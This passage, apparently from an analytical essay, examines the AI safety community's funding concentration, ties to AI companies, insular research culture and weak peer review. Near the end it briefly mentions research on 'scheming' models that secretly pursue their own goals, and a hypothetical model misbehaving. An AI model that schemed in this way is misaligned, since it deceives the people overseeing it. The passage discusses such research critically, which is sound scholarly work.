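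Coefficient Giving's grants, a little over $100 million a year, are not comparable to the $130 million because they pay for a great deal of technical research and training, and foundations have tax reasons to avoid funding lobbying at all. Nobody seems to have published a total for lobbying by safety groups. The spending test in the tax rules caps a charity's lobbying at $1 million, so it would take at least 130 charities, with combined budgets of more than $2 billion, to match the $130 million. The community's 501(c)(4) groups have no such limit, but most are small.

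Anthropic is also hard to classify, because it lobbies for some safety rules and has also drafted a weak bill of its own. Counts of meetings avoid some of these problems. In the year to October 2023, senior European Commission officials held seven meetings on AI with industry for every one with civil society, a category much wider than the safety community. The two sides have spent similar sums in American elections, so the community is weakest in everyday lobbying between campaigns.

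### One large funder

Federal agencies have shown little interest in research on alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values, so organisations rely on donors who already worry about advanced AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a small, close-knit group of these donors. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. GovAI names two other large donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Having several donors gives GovAI some protection if one leaves, but all three have ties to effective altruism and may overlook the same things.

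The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly money from a single source can disappear. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the fund in 2022, and many groups concerned with AI and the long-term future took its grants. The fund dissolved the same year, when FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy was a much steadier funder, which is a strong argument in its favour, but the collapse left the field even more dependent on it.

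A dominant funder also influences what kind of work gets done. Jason Green-Lowe blamed donors' preference for research when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a critic of the community, similarly said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the people who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. If donors had favoured campaigning from the start, governments might have heard a much blunter message.

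Dependence on one donor also makes the community politically vulnerable. *Politico* in 2023 and David Sacks in 2025 could both present many separate organisations as that donor's project. This portrayal was unfair to groups that disagreed about policy, but the grant records made it easy to believe.

### Ties to AI companies

Transformer traces some of the connections through the testing group METR, whose founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies. Paul Christiano moved from OpenAI to the centre where METR began, and then to the American testing institute. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. A developer, a tester, a regulator's adviser and a funder can therefore belong to the same small social circle.

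Transformer's sources said that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith. The connections are also useful, because until recently few people outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model. GovAI's researchers advise companies on their safety frameworks and advise the officials who judge those frameworks, and they probably understand the subject better for doing both. But an official who wants an opinion from someone with no connection to the industry has few people to ask.

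Company control over publication is a more direct problem for governments. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research before release, and said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than scientific quality. Another former researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its dangers. These are two anonymous accounts of one company. If they are accurate, the published research gives officials too favourable a picture of AI, and advocates who rely on it will understate their case.

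### The study of the community's culture

In 2022 Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began to study how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They started with the FTX Future Fund, interviewed people who worked on alignment, and examined the careers advice of 80,000 Hours. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) analyses web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

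They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". The process reinforces itself. A student reads *Superintelligence*, joins a campus group, finds a job through the community's careers advice, and then reads and writes research on its forums. Members take the shared assumptions with them into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed told Overthink that much of the forum research had no peer review and that people built on one another's work very quickly because they felt the matter was urgent. She found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and not all considered themselves effective altruists.

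Ahmed later extended the argument to the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points out that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms. She estimates that about a fifth of those on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field, which may lead readers to mistake a minority view for the consensus.

The study explains well how a small group could supply governments with so many advisers. It is less useful for judging whether those advisers were right, because a closed community can still hold true beliefs. Because the study began with a fund devoted to effective altruist causes, it was bound to find effective altruism at the centre of the field. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other AI communities in depth, so they could not show that this one was more closed than, say, AI ethics. Network studies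 have found that ethics researchers also work mostly with one another.

Some of Ahmed's own criticisms look weaker now. She told Overthink that fears about AI and biological weapons were exaggerated, because instructions had long been online and an attacker would still need a laboratory. The need for a laboratory still matters, but GovAI reports that models have already passed biological capability thresholds that experts had expected them to reach only after 2030. Her question about what society would lose if the community were wrong is better, and the community's leaders seldom answer it in public.

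### Replies from inside

The study drew little response. A post of its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, received three comments, mostly about how hard the text was to read. That is a small sample of opinion, but it doesn't refute the charge of insularity.

The community had been debating the same problem itself. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) includes interviews in which safety researchers discussed the movement's mistakes. In *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a technical safety researcher who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone argues that effective altruists have the wrong views on experience, peer review and the value of forum debate. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the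 usual academic venues. Transformer quotes three reasons: everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

The best defence of publishing without academic review is speed, because a government that needs to know what a new model can do would be badly served by a paper that arrives a year late, however good it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Academic review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers now leave the job to chatbots.

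However, speed does not excuse a lack of checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The gap matters more in safety than in most AI research because showing that a model is safe means showing that dangerous failures won't happen, even under attack, while showing that it can do a task only requires a success. Navaie proposes a code of eight research principles, including independent verification, and different levels of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

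Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI, meaning models that secretly pursue their own goals, could repeat the errors of scientists who believed 50 years ago that they had taught apes language. These researchers take the danger of scheming seriously, but warn that a small, close-knit group of worried authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. If the same group has written and reviewed all the studies, an official can't easily tell a well-tested warning from an overinterpreted one.

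Insularity also narrowed the advice governments received. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for the questions AI raised. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports the views of experts on research with human participants. It finds that researchers in AI safety and ethics prefer to measure how likely a harm is and neglect methods that would show how the harm happens and what it is like for the people affected. A regulator needs both kinds of knowledge, for instance to understand why an employee ignored a warning that a model was misbehaving.

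The community's narrowness also hurt it in public politics. After a violent attack in 2026 that PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. No one can know whether such a coalition would have prevented the attack. The criticism of the community's strategy is fair for most of the period, but it was already becoming less true. In September 2026, consumer and children's groups signed the letter to the Senate that warned of existential risk.
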